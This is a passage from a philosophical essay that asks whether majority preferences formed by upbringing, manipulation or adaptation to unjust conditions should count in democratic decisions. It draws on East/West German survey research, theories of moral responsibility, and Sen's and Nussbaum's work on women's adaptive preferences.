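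These effects are large for a survey but much smaller than people who argue from upbringing usually assume. In the fishing village, all 60 would have voted the other way after a different childhood. With a gap of 16 points, as many as 84 people in every 100 could give the same answer wherever they had grown up, though the number could be lower if changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A shift of that size can still decide whether a law passes. Suppose 40 per cent of westerners and 56 per cent of easterners want the state to take charge of care for the old. In an electorate of 80 westerners and 20 easterners, the proposal gets 43 votes and fails. If all 100 had grown up in the East, it would pass with 56 votes.

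### Differences from before the Wall

This reading uses West Germans to show what East Germans would have thought without communism, which makes sense only if the two populations were alike to begin with. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argued that they were. Average incomes in the two areas were almost identical before the war, and about the same number of constituencies in each area voted mainly for the Social Democrats in the 1898 election.

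In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) examined county records from the 1920s and found that the populations of what became East and West Germany already differed considerably.

| Average across counties, without Berlin | Later West Germany | Later East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
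| Blue-collar share of the workforce, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Protestant share of the population, 1925 | 49% | 91% |

The contrast in voting held even among counties within 100 kilometres of the later border. This is less surprising given that the Allies, who agreed on the line in 1944 before their armies had met, ran it along the boundaries of old states and provinces with their own histories.

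By 1961, when the Wall closed the last easy route, about a fifth of the East's population had left for the West. The migrants were better educated than native westerners, more often had white-collar jobs or their own businesses, and in later surveys saw a smaller role for the state. Their move would have made the East more favourable to the state and the West less so, regardless of what schools taught. Some convinced communists went the other way, and six of the 19 members of East Germany's Politburo between 1949 and 1961 came from what is now western Germany.

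Becker and colleagues did not recalculate the 1997 gap, and they claim only that older differences and migration may account for some of it. The age pattern partly answers them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the older easterners had also had the chance to leave before 1961 and had stayed. The changes in opinion between 1997 and 2002 are better evidence, since a fixed difference between two kinds of people would not have shrunk when they began living under the same system. Communism probably caused a good part of the gap, but nobody can say exactly how much.

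This correction is serious for an economist who wants to know what communism did, but it matters less to the argument about upbringing. If a pensioner in Leipzig favours state pensions because her grandfather was a Social Democratic printer, she chose neither her grandfather nor the regime. Migration is the exception, because a man who left for Hamburg in 1955 because he couldn't stand state control chose surroundings to suit his opinions. The third step of the argument, that unchosen causes produced the majority's opinion, is therefore true of many Germans but only partly true of him.

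Genes are another cause of political opinion that people don't choose. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers attribute any greater political agreement between identical twins to genes. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing made this comparison with a large sample of American twins in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005). They attributed roughly two fifths of the variation in overall conservatism to genes, and about half as much to the home the twins had shared. For party loyalty, the home mattered more than genes. Critics object that parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which would inflate the genetic share. The estimates also concern differences among Americans, so they can't explain why Saxony differs from Bavaria. Still, setting aside the effects of upbringing wouldn't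 leave a freely chosen opinion, because the effects of genes would remain.

### The western majority had causes too

After reunification, western voters outnumbered eastern ones by about four to one, so the West could win any vote that divided the country along the old border. An easterner who lost such a vote might complain that westerners trusted private insurance only because they had grown up in places like Stuttgart. A westerner could reply with an equally good explanation, that the easterner trusted the state only because she had grown up in Leipzig.

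Because the research studies the effect of communism with the West as the baseline, it is easy to miss that West Germany also formed its public. The comparison measures only the difference between the two groups, so the same figures could be reported as the effect of capitalism on people's preferences. Some of the later change also came from the West, where people became more favourable to state provision on three of the five questions between 1997 and 2002.

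The 40 villagers have the advantage of asking only to be left alone, whereas eastern and western German voters both wanted laws. State pensions need taxes, and private ones need courts that will enforce contracts and protect savings from people who have none. The private system may use less force, as a libertarian would say, but that is one of the opinions in dispute, and it too is more common in some places than in others.

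Suppose someone applies the control version and discounts every opinion with unchosen origins. The western majority loses its justification for a law on private pensions, and the eastern minority loses its objection to that law, since a preference for state pensions acquired in Leipzig is no more chosen than a preference for private ones acquired in Stuttgart. The country still needs a pension system, but if 80 votes and 20 votes both count for nothing, the control version offers no way to choose one.

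The argument then undermines itself. Its first step, that people who coerce others owe them a justification, is a moral judgement that its supporters learned from somebody. If unchosen origins deprive a judgement of all weight, this one has none either, and the majority owes nobody a justification. The third step has a similar problem, even though there is good evidence for it. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that easterners were 11 percentage points more likely than comparable westerners to agree that social conditions determine the possibilities in their lives. That is close to the claim that social conditions determine people's opinions. Living in East Germany apparently made people more likely to believe it, so on the control version their belief would carry no weight, whatever the evidence.

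A defender of the argument might fairly say that she is only borrowing the majority's assumptions to show what follows from them, as sceptics often do. But it follows that nobody has a justification or a complaint, so the argument doesn't help someone who wants the police to leave her alone.

### Whether voters must be responsible for their characters

The control version still appeals to people because it draws on a serious thought about responsibility, which Galen Strawson develops in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). He argues that people do what they do because of the way they are. To be ultimately responsible for what they do, they would have to be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least for their character and values. They would need to have chosen their character earlier, and they could have done so only by relying on values they already had. Being responsible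 for those values would require a still earlier choice, and so on back to infancy. Nobody can complete this series, so Strawson concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. The argument doesn't depend on whether physical laws determine everything that happens, since a random event in someone's brain would not make him responsible for his character either.

Strawson meant the kind of responsibility that would make it fair to reward people in heaven or torment them in hell. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for acts whose causes lie outside their control, answer that ordinary life requires a less demanding kind. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), connected a person's freedom to whether he wants to be moved by the desire he acts on. An addict who hates his craving but gives in to it lacks something that a willing addict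 has, although neither chose the craving.

Susan Wolf thought Frankfurt's test was not quite enough. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) she imagined JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up at his father's side and comes to rule in the same way. JoJo sends people to be tortured on a whim, yet he passes the test because he approves of the kind of man he is when he thinks about it. Wolf nevertheless doubted that he was fully responsible, because his childhood had left him unable to see that what he did was wrong. On her view, an upbringing is not an excuse just because it was unchosen, but it may be one if it destroys the ability to recognise and correct one's mistakes.

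Wolf's condition does not disqualify many German voters. Easterners had grown up with a controlled press, but unlike JoJo, they could still question what they had been taught. Hundreds of thousands of them marched against their government in 1989, and many later changed their minds about what a state should do.

Voting may not require any kind of responsibility for one's opinions. People have a vote because the decision will affect them and somebody has to make it, not as a reward for forming their opinions well. A surgeon still needs a patient's consent when the patient refuses an operation out of a fear of surgery that she picked up from her mother and didn't choose. Her case is easier than a voter's because she decides only for herself, while a voter helps to decide for others. But requiring ultimate responsibility would disqualify anyone from governing others, including kings, judges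 and experts, so it gives no reason to prefer a minority's wishes to a majority's.

Strawson's argument has more force against punishment. If nobody is ultimately responsible for his character, then a villager who fishes on Sunday doesn't deserve to suffer for it, in Strawson's sense of "deserve". The village could still fine him to discourage others if the ban had a good purpose, but it couldn't claim that he deserved the fine. Laws that rest mainly on the majority's indignation, as Devlin thought some could, would therefore lose important support.

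### When the cause of an opinion is a reason to doubt it

Rejecting a belief as false only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan credited a family goddess with revealing formulas to him. That would be a poor reason to accept the formulas, but it was no reason to reject them, because other mathematicians could look for proofs. The easterner and the westerner would each commit the fallacy if they concluded that the other's belief was false because it was learned at home.

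They would not commit it by saying "you learned that at home, so you should check". Vavova's test allows this because learning a belief's cause sometimes gives people an independent reason to think they are mistaken, though it is hard to say when it does.

In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White doubts that learning what caused a belief does much on its own to undermine it. He suggests that much of the force of such discoveries comes from the disagreement they reveal. Someone who learns that she would have held the opposite opinion if she had grown up elsewhere also learns that people elsewhere do hold it, and that some of them may be as intelligent and well informed as she is. If White is right, the easterner's challenge adds little to what a westerner could have learned by discussing pensions with her and finding that she had thought about them. The challenge may still be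 useful, because people surrounded by others who agree with them tend to forget that anybody disagrees.

Amia Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) raises a different possibility, that some people are lucky in the origins of their beliefs. A girl whose family opposed slavery was luckier than a planter's son. Many philosophers would say that she knew slavery was wrong, even if she couldn't have proved that her family was a reliable guide. This seems right about knowledge, and it explains why we need not doubt a belief just because it came from our upbringing. But her luck is a weak basis for making other people obey. The planter's son also thought he had been born into the right family. Her luck in her parents wouldn't persuade him, and shouldn't, so she would have had to show him something about slavery itself.

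Opinions about state pensions have several parts, and the test gives different results for each. One part, whether private insurance leaves many old people poor, is a question of fact. An official newspaper in East Berlin would have praised the state's provision whether or not it was any good, so someone who relied only on the newspaper has strong reason to doubt what she read. She has less reason to doubt what she saw when her own mother retired. A western child whose father sold life insurance is in much the same position, because he had reason to praise private insurance whether or not it was any good.

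Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln considered whether easterners might have found that parts of their old system worked better. They replied that westerners should then want those policies too, unless the two groups had different information. The two groups very likely did have different information, because by 2002 older easterners had lived under both systems and very few westerners had. The eastern minority may therefore have been better placed to judge this question than the majority, though their memories of East Germany can be selective. Their experience at least gives westerners a reason to listen to them, whether or not they already agree.

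Other parts of the opinion are values or plain preferences. A person may want to live in a country where the state looks after the old, and how she came to want this can't show that her wish is false. If she thinks that justice requires it, she is making a moral judgement, and she can ask whether her reasons would convince someone who grew up in Stuttgart. If they wouldn't, and she can find no fault in his reasoning, both of them should be less sure of their views.

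How much this matters depends on the law. A country needs some arrangement for its old people, so two groups with shaken confidence must still choose one, and it's probably sensible to choose one that a later majority can change. But a country doesn't need a law against private sexual acts, so a majority that has reason to doubt its judgement about them can leave people alone. If it instead sends a man to prison for ten years and later changes its mind, he can't get those years back.

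### Voters who follow their leaders

According to the independence version, opinions are objectionable when other people produced them by bypassing reason, as a hypnotist does. Politicians try to decide elections, and Lovett (2020) argues in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* that they form their voters' opinions more often than voters form theirs.

Lovett begins by asking why it would matter if voters were ignorant, irrational and easily led. Unequal power can't be the whole explanation, because something would still be wrong if all voters were equally ignorant. Lovett thinks democracy is valuable partly because it lets citizens author their laws together, much as two people can write a book together. He imagines a country whose brilliant founder wrote an unchangeable constitution that settles nearly everything. Its citizens are well governed, and they are equal because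 none of them has any power over what the constitution covers, but they have no part in making their laws.

Authorship of this kind, which Lovett calls democratic autonomy, depends on conditions that people can meet to varying degrees. Voters need to know enough to tell which option fits their basic values. Their choices and reasoning must also be somewhat independent of other people. Lovett illustrates this with a graduate who has just interviewed at a bank and is wondering whether to become a philosopher instead. A stranger in a bar, who secretly wants the same job, plays on the graduate's pride and gets him to withdraw his application. The graduate made the decision, but the stranger's influence made it less his own.

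Influence by argument does not breach the condition. If politicians gave good reasons and voters weighed them, the voters' opinions would still be their own. Lovett doubts that this usually happens, and he relies on two sets of evidence.

The first comes from Gabriel Lenz, who looked for surveys of the same people before and after an issue became prominent. In the American election of 2000, George W. Bush wanted to let people invest some of their social security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore did not. About 70 per cent of the public supported the idea before the two candidates debated it on television. Afterwards, almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who had learned his position adopted it, and Bush supporters who had been against investment became much more likely to favour it. Many people had changed their view of the policy to match their candidate's, whereas they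 would have switched candidates if they had been choosing by policy. Lovett reports that Lenz examined nine further cases and found clear evidence of the same pattern in seven.

In the second, a field experiment, David Broockman and Daniel Butler persuaded American state legislators to write to constituents who disagreed with them about a policy. Letters that merely stated the legislator's position moved opinion towards it, and adding more arguments did not move opinion further.

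Following politicians like this has two likely explanations. People may be saving effort by assuming that their party is usually right, or they may want their side to look good and talk themselves into whatever it says. In laboratory studies that Lovett cites, people took longer to reach an opinion when they knew the parties' positions. That fits the second explanation better, since a shortcut ought to save time. Lovett argues that politicians who gain support through this self-persuasion exploit a failure of reason, as Iago exploits Othello's jealousy, and that this makes the resulting opinions less the voters' own.

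He thinks the shortcut is suspect too, though he is less sure about it. He imagines a brilliant speaker who could convince anyone of anything and who happens today to give good reasons for eating vegetables. The listener ends up with a correct belief and good reasons for it, but could easily have come to believe nonsense if the speaker had been in a different mood. Lovett argues that a voter who trusts her party is in a similar position. She thinks the same kind of trust has misled the other party's voters, and her own party is surely not always right.

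Lovett's conclusion about legitimacy depends on a view he finds in Rousseau and in the contemporary philosopher Anna Stilz, that state coercion is less objectionable when it makes people follow their own autonomous will. If that is right, and if voters are as easily led as he believes, then the laws do not express an autonomous will, and the state may lack permission to enforce them. Handing decisions to experts would not restore that permission, in his view, because an interest rate set by a central bank expresses the bank's will. But if the laws already fail to express voters' autonomous will, there is one less reason to refuse to hand decisions to experts.

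This is the most promising form of the argument against majorities so far. It explains what is wrong with some opinions without condemning every opinion that has a cause, and it rests on evidence about how voters behave. But the evidence on letters doesn't show that the constituents were irrational. Someone who knows little about a subject may reasonably give weight to the view of a person whose job is to study it, as patients do with doctors, and the experiment could not distinguish such trust from blind loyalty. The conclusion about legitimacy also depends on a view that was always hard to apply to people who lose a vote. The 40 villagers do not want the fishing ban, however carefully the 60 thought about it. They can be its joint authors only in that they accept a shared way of making decisions, and if that is what makes the ban legitimate, the quality of the majority's reasoning may matter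 less than Lovett supposes.

### Whether upbringing is a kind of manipulation

Lovett writes about politicians and adult voters, and he doesn't discuss parents. His two tests give different answers about them.

Most parents pass the test about exploiting irrationality. A small child is not irrational to believe her mother, because she has no better source, so her mother isn't exploiting a flaw in her reasoning by teaching her to share her toys or keep Sunday quiet. It would be different if a mother told her teenage son that doubting the family's politics would make his grandmother ill. That would work through guilt and fear at an age when he could have considered reasons, much as in the case of the stranger in the bar.

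The reliability test is much harder to pass. Under it, an influence undermines autonomy if it could easily have produced a false or badly supported belief. Children believe what their parents tell them, and other parents would have told them something else, so nearly every upbringing in Leipzig and Stuttgart fails. Most of the moral views that people on any side of any vote first learned at home also fail, and the independence version again becomes an argument that disqualifies everyone. This is a good reason to rely on the narrower test and to treat the case of the brilliant speaker as a warning about trusting people too much.

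Lovett's own account also depends on upbringing. He says voters choose autonomously when they know which option fits their core values. Those values have to exist before the choice, and nobody is born with views on abortion or military intervention. If getting values from other people destroyed autonomy, an autonomous choice would have no values to express. A more reasonable requirement is that people remain able to revise the values they started with. That ability is close to what JoJo lacked and to what Mill wanted from free discussion.

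East Germany put this ability under pressure. A single party controlled the schools, the press and television, and it punished people who argued back. Western children also absorbed opinions they hadn't chosen, but from parents, churches, teachers and newspapers that disagreed with one another, so no single person or party controlled their votes. Experiments with school curricula confirm that states can deliberately change opinions, and the danger to an equal vote grows when one group controls most of what people hear. It also matters whether people can leave, and East Germans could not do so after 1961.

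Even so, the party's success was limited. Many East Germans watched western television, and the marches of 1989 suggest that the party had not replaced their judgement with its own. Some of what easterners believed in 1997 probably came from the party, but some came from the Saxon labour movement and some from losing jobs in the 1990s, when unemployment in the East was about twice the western rate. No survey can separate these influences in one pensioner's opinion, and an official who claimed to do so would be guessing.

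Such guesses are dangerous because the majority generally gets to decide who counts as indoctrinated, whereas people who make the argument about upbringing usually mean to protect a minority from the majority. If anyone in reunited Germany held opinions formed by methods that bypass reasoning, it was most likely the easterners, who were the minority. A western politician could have used the independence version to say that their votes merely expressed the old regime's views and deserved less attention. It is safer to apply the independence version to methods of influence, by objecting to censorship and to a monopoly over schools, and to leave everyone's vote alone. That remedy doesn't address the fact that people can also come to accept a bad position merely because they have never had a better one, without any party or parent having set out to persuade them.

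## Women's acceptance of unequal treatment and laws that create their own support

In 1944, the year after a famine killed between two and three million people in Bengal, the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed villagers around Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Among the widowers, 48.5 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, a difference the economist Amartya Sen later drew attention to in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Widows in rural Bengal had little property and seldom remarried, so it would be surprising if they really were so much healthier. Sen thought the widows had come to expect very little and no longer saw poor health as something to report.

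Nearly all of the gap comes from the word "indifferent", which 45.6 per cent of the widowers and none of the widows chose. About 2.9 per cent of the widowers and 2.5 per cent of the widows chose "ill", which has a clearer medical meaning. The survey doesn't show that the widows were sicker than the widowers, so Sen's interpretation needs other evidence. Men could remarry more easily, so those who were still widowers may have been older or frailer. Some widows may also have been careful about what they told a stranger while their in-laws were listening.

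Such surveys can easily mislead, as Sen knew. In a different survey of the same famine, a researcher asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and found more men than women among the dead. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) points out that more women than men received this food, and a woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family because her husband is one of them. Fuller data showed no unusual excess of male deaths.

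Other evidence suggests that contentment can hide deprivation. Women tend to outlive men when they get the same food and medical care, but India had only 935 women for every 1,000 men in 1981, down from 972 in 1901. Yet observers often reported that a typical rural woman, asked about her own welfare, would not understand the question or would answer it for her whole family. Sen later noted a similar pattern across Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, who had far worse medical care, reported the least.

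In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Trivandrum, in southern India, for most of her working life. Men at the kiln could move on to better-paid work moulding bricks, but women could not, and they earned less than the men even though the carrying was exhausting. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma didn't protest and seemed to accept the arrangement as the way things were. It is hard to tell from this whether she thought the pay was fair, because a woman who thinks her pay is outrageous, but knows she would only lose her job by complaining, may behave the same way.

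Acceptance can also help an unequal arrangement survive. Sen describes the household as a mixture of cooperation and conflict, because a couple gain from living together but still have to divide what they have. He argues that a woman will tend to get a smaller share if she would fare badly on her own, if she gives little weight to her own well-being, or if the family thinks she contributes little. A smaller share often includes less schooling and less paid work, which weakens her position in later disputes and may weaken her daughters' too. Sen cites Maria Mies's study of women in Narsapur who made lace for the world market. Employers recruited them as housewives with time to spare, and the women thought of lace-making as a supplement to their husbands' work, so they could not bargain for a fair wage.

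Women who earned money outside the home often saw things differently. In Zarina Bhatty's study of women in the cheap-cigarette industry in Allahabad, which Sen also cites, most had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it, and many thought that women should have an income of their own. Some may have held that view before they took the job, but the study fits Sen's claim that women's ideas of what they are due can change with their circumstances.

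### The fox and the grapes

Utilitarians judge policies by how happy they make people or how far they satisfy people's wants, so it is awkward for them to object to the treatment of anyone who has stopped wanting anything better. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), explained the difficulty with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. On the utilitarian view, nothing is lost by keeping the grapes from the fox, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the standard of social choice when the wants themselves may be "shaped by a process that preempts the choice".

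Elster's objection is narrower than the control version of the argument against majorities. He objects to the fox's attitude because the fox's exclusion from the grapes produced it, and the attitude would then be used to justify the exclusion. He doesn't object to a want merely because its holder didn't choose it, so thirst still counts.

An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to the few options a person had. The fable doesn't distinguish between two ways this can happen. The fox may have talked himself into a false belief about the grapes, or he may have lost his taste for that kind of grape. Likewise, a widow may wrongly believe she is healthy, or she may know her health is poor and no longer hope for better. A doctor could correct the false belief, but a diagnosis alone wouldn't restore her hope. The Singur survey recorded what people said about their health, so it is only indirect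 evidence of their preferences.

People also adjust their wants on purpose. A violinist who injures her hand may decide to stop longing for the concert hall and teach herself to love conducting. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't regard it as a failure of autonomy. Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), distinguishes it from adaptation by what the person can know about her own motives. In adaptation, he argues, she is necessarily unaware of what explains her new preference, and he calls this covert influence. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he admitted to himself why he had started. The violinist knows why she took up conducting, and knowing it doesn't spoil her plan. Colburn adds that she might even ask someone else to change her tastes by covert methods, since what matters is that she decided on the change herself.

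Preferences can also change through ordinary learning. A farmer's son who moves to the city may come to prefer it because he has now tried both kinds of life. Elster distinguishes learning from habituation by asking whether the preference would reverse if the person's old circumstances returned. If the son goes back to the farm and soon prefers farming again, he had only got used to city life, whereas a lasting preference for the city would probably mean he had learned something there.

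### A law with its own majority

When a whole population adapts to a law, a majority may support it only because they have lived under it. For example, a farming country of 100 adults could have either of two inheritance laws. Under law A, only sons inherit land, and under law B, sons and daughters inherit equal shares. Whichever law the country has, 70 of the 100 adults come to prefer it after a generation.

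| Law in force | Prefer A | Prefer B | Result of following the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | Keep A |
| B | 30 | 70 | Keep B |

Switching from A to B would leave 70 people with a law they don't want, and so would switching from B to A. Anyone who judges laws by how many people they satisfy must therefore endorse whichever law already exists. Comparing the two laws after everyone has had time to adapt favors neither, because each would then satisfy 70 people.

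The numbers needn't match. If 75 people came to prefer B while living under it, the long-run comparison would favour B. But it would favour A if a government kept that law, censored every criticism of it and got 95 people to approve. Choosing whichever law produces the most approval would therefore reward successful propaganda.

If nobody in the country simply wants whichever law it lacks, then 30 people prefer A under either law, 30 prefer B under either law, and 40 prefer whichever law they are used to. The 40 give each law its majority when it is in force, and without them the two laws tie. So even a perfect method of finding the adapted preferences would only show that neither law has much independent support, and the country would still need another reason to choose between them.

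Real populations are probably less pliable. The gap between East and West Germans on the role of the state was around 16 percentage points, compared with 40 here. Car insurance offers a closer match. Around 1990, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a full right to sue after an accident and a cheaper policy with a limited right. New Jersey gave drivers the limited right unless they asked for the full one, and Pennsylvania did the reverse. Eric Johnson and colleagues, in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), reported that about 20 per cent of drivers in New Jersey chose the full right, while about 75 per cent in Pennsylvania kept it. Many of these drivers may simply have ignored a form, so the figures don't prove that they had come to like what they had. But the difference between the states does show that a legislator in either one would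 be unwise to treat the figures as evidence that drivers wanted the existing rule.

One argument for law B doesn't depend on discounting anybody. Under B, a daughter who thinks the land should stay with her brother can give him her share, while under A, a daughter who wants land can't inherit any. Law B therefore lets more people live as they wish, much as repealing the ban on Sunday fishing would let some villagers fish and others stay at home. A supporter of A might answer that equal shares split farms into useless strips and turn brothers and sisters against each other, which affects everyone. Families may also put so much pressure on daughters to sign their shares away that they have little real choice. These objections are serious, and the country would have to look into them. But the argument is about freedom and the effects of each law, and its strength doesn't depend on whether 30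 people or 70 currently agree with it.

### Sunstein and the question of who decides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded from examples like these that a democracy should not base its laws only on existing preferences. John Ferejohn describes this view and replies to it in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* (1993). Sunstein thinks a government may override people's choices as consumers in three kinds of case. In the first, citizens have reached a considered collective judgement that conflicts with their private choices, as when people watch trivial television but vote to pay for serious programmes. In the second, people have adapted to unjust conditions or unduly limited options. In the third, which includes addiction, a series of choices that each seem attractive leaves a person worse off over a lifetime.

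The second case is law A. If the law helped to produce people's preference for it, a minister who defends it by pointing to that preference is arguing in a circle. He would still influence people by leaving the law alone, because somebody has to inherit the land and either rule will affect what children grow up expecting. Sunstein wants citizens to discuss what they want and why, and he denies that private wants should settle the matter before that discussion. He doesn't infer from the law's influence on preferences that the state may impose any preference it likes.

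Ferejohn describes a sceptical reply he calls Burkean, after the conservative writer Edmund Burke. A Burkean can accept that laws shape preferences but doubts that anyone can predict how. Even if officials could predict it, they might not want to use the knowledge well, and it is risky to let people with coercive powers try. Ferejohn notes that the same scepticism applies to markets, families and old laws, which also shape preferences. A Burkean has no general reason to trust them more than a government. So not knowing the effects of law B isn't in itself a reason to keep law A.

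The worry that officials could dismiss anyone who disagrees with them is harder to answer. An official who is allowed to disregard preferences formed by unjust conditions can say that the wives who support law A have adapted to it and that the husbands who support it are protecting their privileges, and then ignore both. He may be right about many of them, but he would be tempted to say this even if he were wrong.

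Elster, in *The Market and the Forum* (1986), considers a version of this objection, that any remedy would be worse than the problem. He answers that it wrongly assumes we must either count preferences as they stand or censor them, when people can also change one another's minds through public discussion. A son who speaks at a village meeting can't easily argue that he should get all the land because he would like it. He has to give a reason that could appeal to his sisters, and in time he may come to take such reasons seriously. Elster acknowledges that people sometimes come to believe what they say merely to avoid the discomfort of insincerity. That would be another way of acquiring a preference without reasoning.

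Laws can also change minds by giving people evidence. Since the 1990s India has reserved a share of village council leaderships for women, and in West Bengal officials chose the villages at random. In *Powerful Women* (2009), Lori Beaman and colleagues asked villagers to judge identical descriptions and speeches attributed to imaginary male or female leaders. In villages that had never had a reserved post, men rated the woman as less effective. Where a woman had led the council, this bias disappeared, although men still said they preferred male leaders. The law had corrected a mistaken belief about women's competence without changing that preference, which counts against the simple view that people come to like whatever law they live under. Nobody should want to discount a change of opinion that comes from evidence in this way.

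### Three ways to decide which preferences to discount

A legislator who wants to discount some preferences needs a way to tell which ones. Elster looks at both their history and their content. For history he uses autonomy, which he admits he can't define. Instead he lists causes that count against a preference, such as adjusting to what is possible, following other people, sticking to old habits, or rebelling against any of these. The list is far too broad to test voters' preferences, because conformity and habit explain much of what anyone wants.

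Colburn's idea of covert influence is more precise. It resembles Lovett's condition that a voter's reasoning should be somewhat independent of other people, except that the influence need not come from another person. But it may not rule out some of the cases that troubled Sen. Jayamma may have known that she stopped hoping for a better job because no woman ever got one, in which case the influence wasn't covert. Colburn leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough to make a preference independent, and he accepts that a person's situation may be wrong even when her preference is her own.

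John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), starts from the person's own view of how she came to want something. Roughly, she is autonomous if she didn't resist that process when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her reflection must also be free of self-deception and of anything else that prevents her from thinking clearly. A woman who learns that she values modesty because her mother praised it, and is glad of it, counts as autonomous. This result is attractive because it allows desires formed by upbringing to be autonomous. But the last condition is difficult to apply. If an upbringing can teach a girl to want less than her brother, it can also teach her to approve of how she learned it, and an observer can't easily tell whether her approval came from clear thinking.

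Nussbaum judges a law mainly by its content. She lists ten central capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be, including good health, bodily safety and the right to hold property on equal terms with others. She holds that a government must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, even people who are content with less. It should secure the opportunity without forcing anyone to use it, so a woman with enough food may still fast and a daughter with a share of the land may still give it away. On this approach, law B is better than law A under either majority.

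The list therefore breaks the tie, but only by giving up the idea that preferences should decide. Critics can also object that upbringing shapes the views of any philosopher who writes such a list. Nussbaum answers that she revised hers in discussion with people from many cultures, and that they can accept it from different religious and moral starting points. Some versions of her approach also depend on what people themselves have reason to value. Clark (2009) observes in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that writers often use adaptation to argue for judging lives by capabilities, but that it is a problem for that approach too. If deprivation can make a woman want less, it may also lead her to think fewer capabilities are worth having.

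How a person acquired a desire also doesn't determine whether the desire is good. Elster mentions that someone may acquire an admirable desire through conformity, and he can't rule out that someone might arrive at a spiteful one autonomously. A legislator who considered only how desires were formed would have to discount the admirable desire and accept the spiteful one.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader focuses on preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that they would probably change if they could examine them and had better conditions. A woman who eats last and least because her family has always done so may stop when there is more food and somebody asks her about it. A nun who eats little for religious reasons probably won't change how she eats. Khader doesn't assume that the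 first woman is irrational or lacks autonomy, since she may be choosing the best of the poor options she has.

This seems the most useful of the tests, because someone can often try it. A development agency can offer women paid work or separate bank accounts and then see whether they still want what they wanted before. Bhatty's cigarette workers suggest that some would not. But asking what people would want under better conditions is not enough by itself. In the country with two laws, 40 of A's supporters would switch to B if they lived under B, and 40 of B's supporters would switch to A if they lived under A. To say that only the first group has adapted to something bad, one needs a reason to think that equal inheritance is the better condition. Khader has such a reason because she also relies on an account of flourishing, but this again raises the question of who writes that account.

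### In defence of adaptive preferences

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks that others have been too quick to condemn adaptive preferences. Most sensible people fit their ambitions to what they can achieve. A man who is too short for professional basketball and comes to love coaching hasn't deceived himself, and he would gain little from a lifetime of regret. Bruckner therefore presumes that a preference adapted to limited options is rational and worth pursuing if the person endorses it on reflection. He concedes that it is hard to say how much reflection this takes. Unthinking agreement isn't enough, but the standard can't be full knowledge of every alternative, because no one has that.

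Sen partly agrees, saying that it can make good sense to limit one's desires to what seems feasible, because this protects people from constant disappointment. But a widow who wisely stops hoping for better food is no less hungry, and her wisdom doesn't excuse those who could have fed her. Bruckner gives her a good reason to live by her adapted preference, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to keep her options as they are. The basketball player's case also differs from Jayamma's because nobody made him short, while other people made the rule that kept her from moulding bricks and could change it.

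Another objection is that discounting women's acceptance insults the women it is meant to help. It seems to tell a woman that she doesn't know her own mind, which others have often told her for years. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan discusses women in a religious community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. They complained about the discomfort and the lack of education, but they also valued the respect that seclusion brought them. Narayan argues that such women are bargaining within tight limits, and that it is wrong to see them as dupes who believe everything their community taught them. Elizabeth Barnes makes a related point about disability. If others dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptation only because they already assume that disability is bad, nothing a disabled person says could count against that assumption.

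This objection is strongest when the only evidence of adaptation is that someone's preference looks strange to an outsider. It is weaker when there is separate evidence of harm, such as malnutrition or early death. A doctor can diagnose anaemia in a widow without questioning her judgment. Sen warns against treating women as passive recipients of help when they could be agents, and he thinks their political activity may be especially important in changing what everyone takes for granted.

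Looking for adaptation only among the badly treated would also be unfair. Sen writes that an unequal division can come to seem natural to everyone involved. A husband who has always eaten first has adapted to his privileges, just as his wife has adapted to going without, and he has less reason than she does to question the arrangement. A legislator who discounts the wife's contentment with law A because A produced it should discount the husband's support for the same reason.

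### Discounting a preference without taking away a vote

Discounting a preference means giving it less weight as a reason for a law. A minister in the country with law A could then no longer argue that unequal inheritance is fair because women don't mind it. Women who prefer A could still campaign for it, their votes would still count, and they might still win.

Her wishes for herself should also be treated differently from her votes. Elster contrasts the market, where a consumer chooses between things that affect only him, with the forum, where citizens choose for one another. If the woman leaves her own land to her brother, that is largely her affair, but if she votes to stop every other daughter from inheriting, those daughters may ask her for reasons, and being used to the law isn't a good reason. They may ask the same of the men who vote with her.

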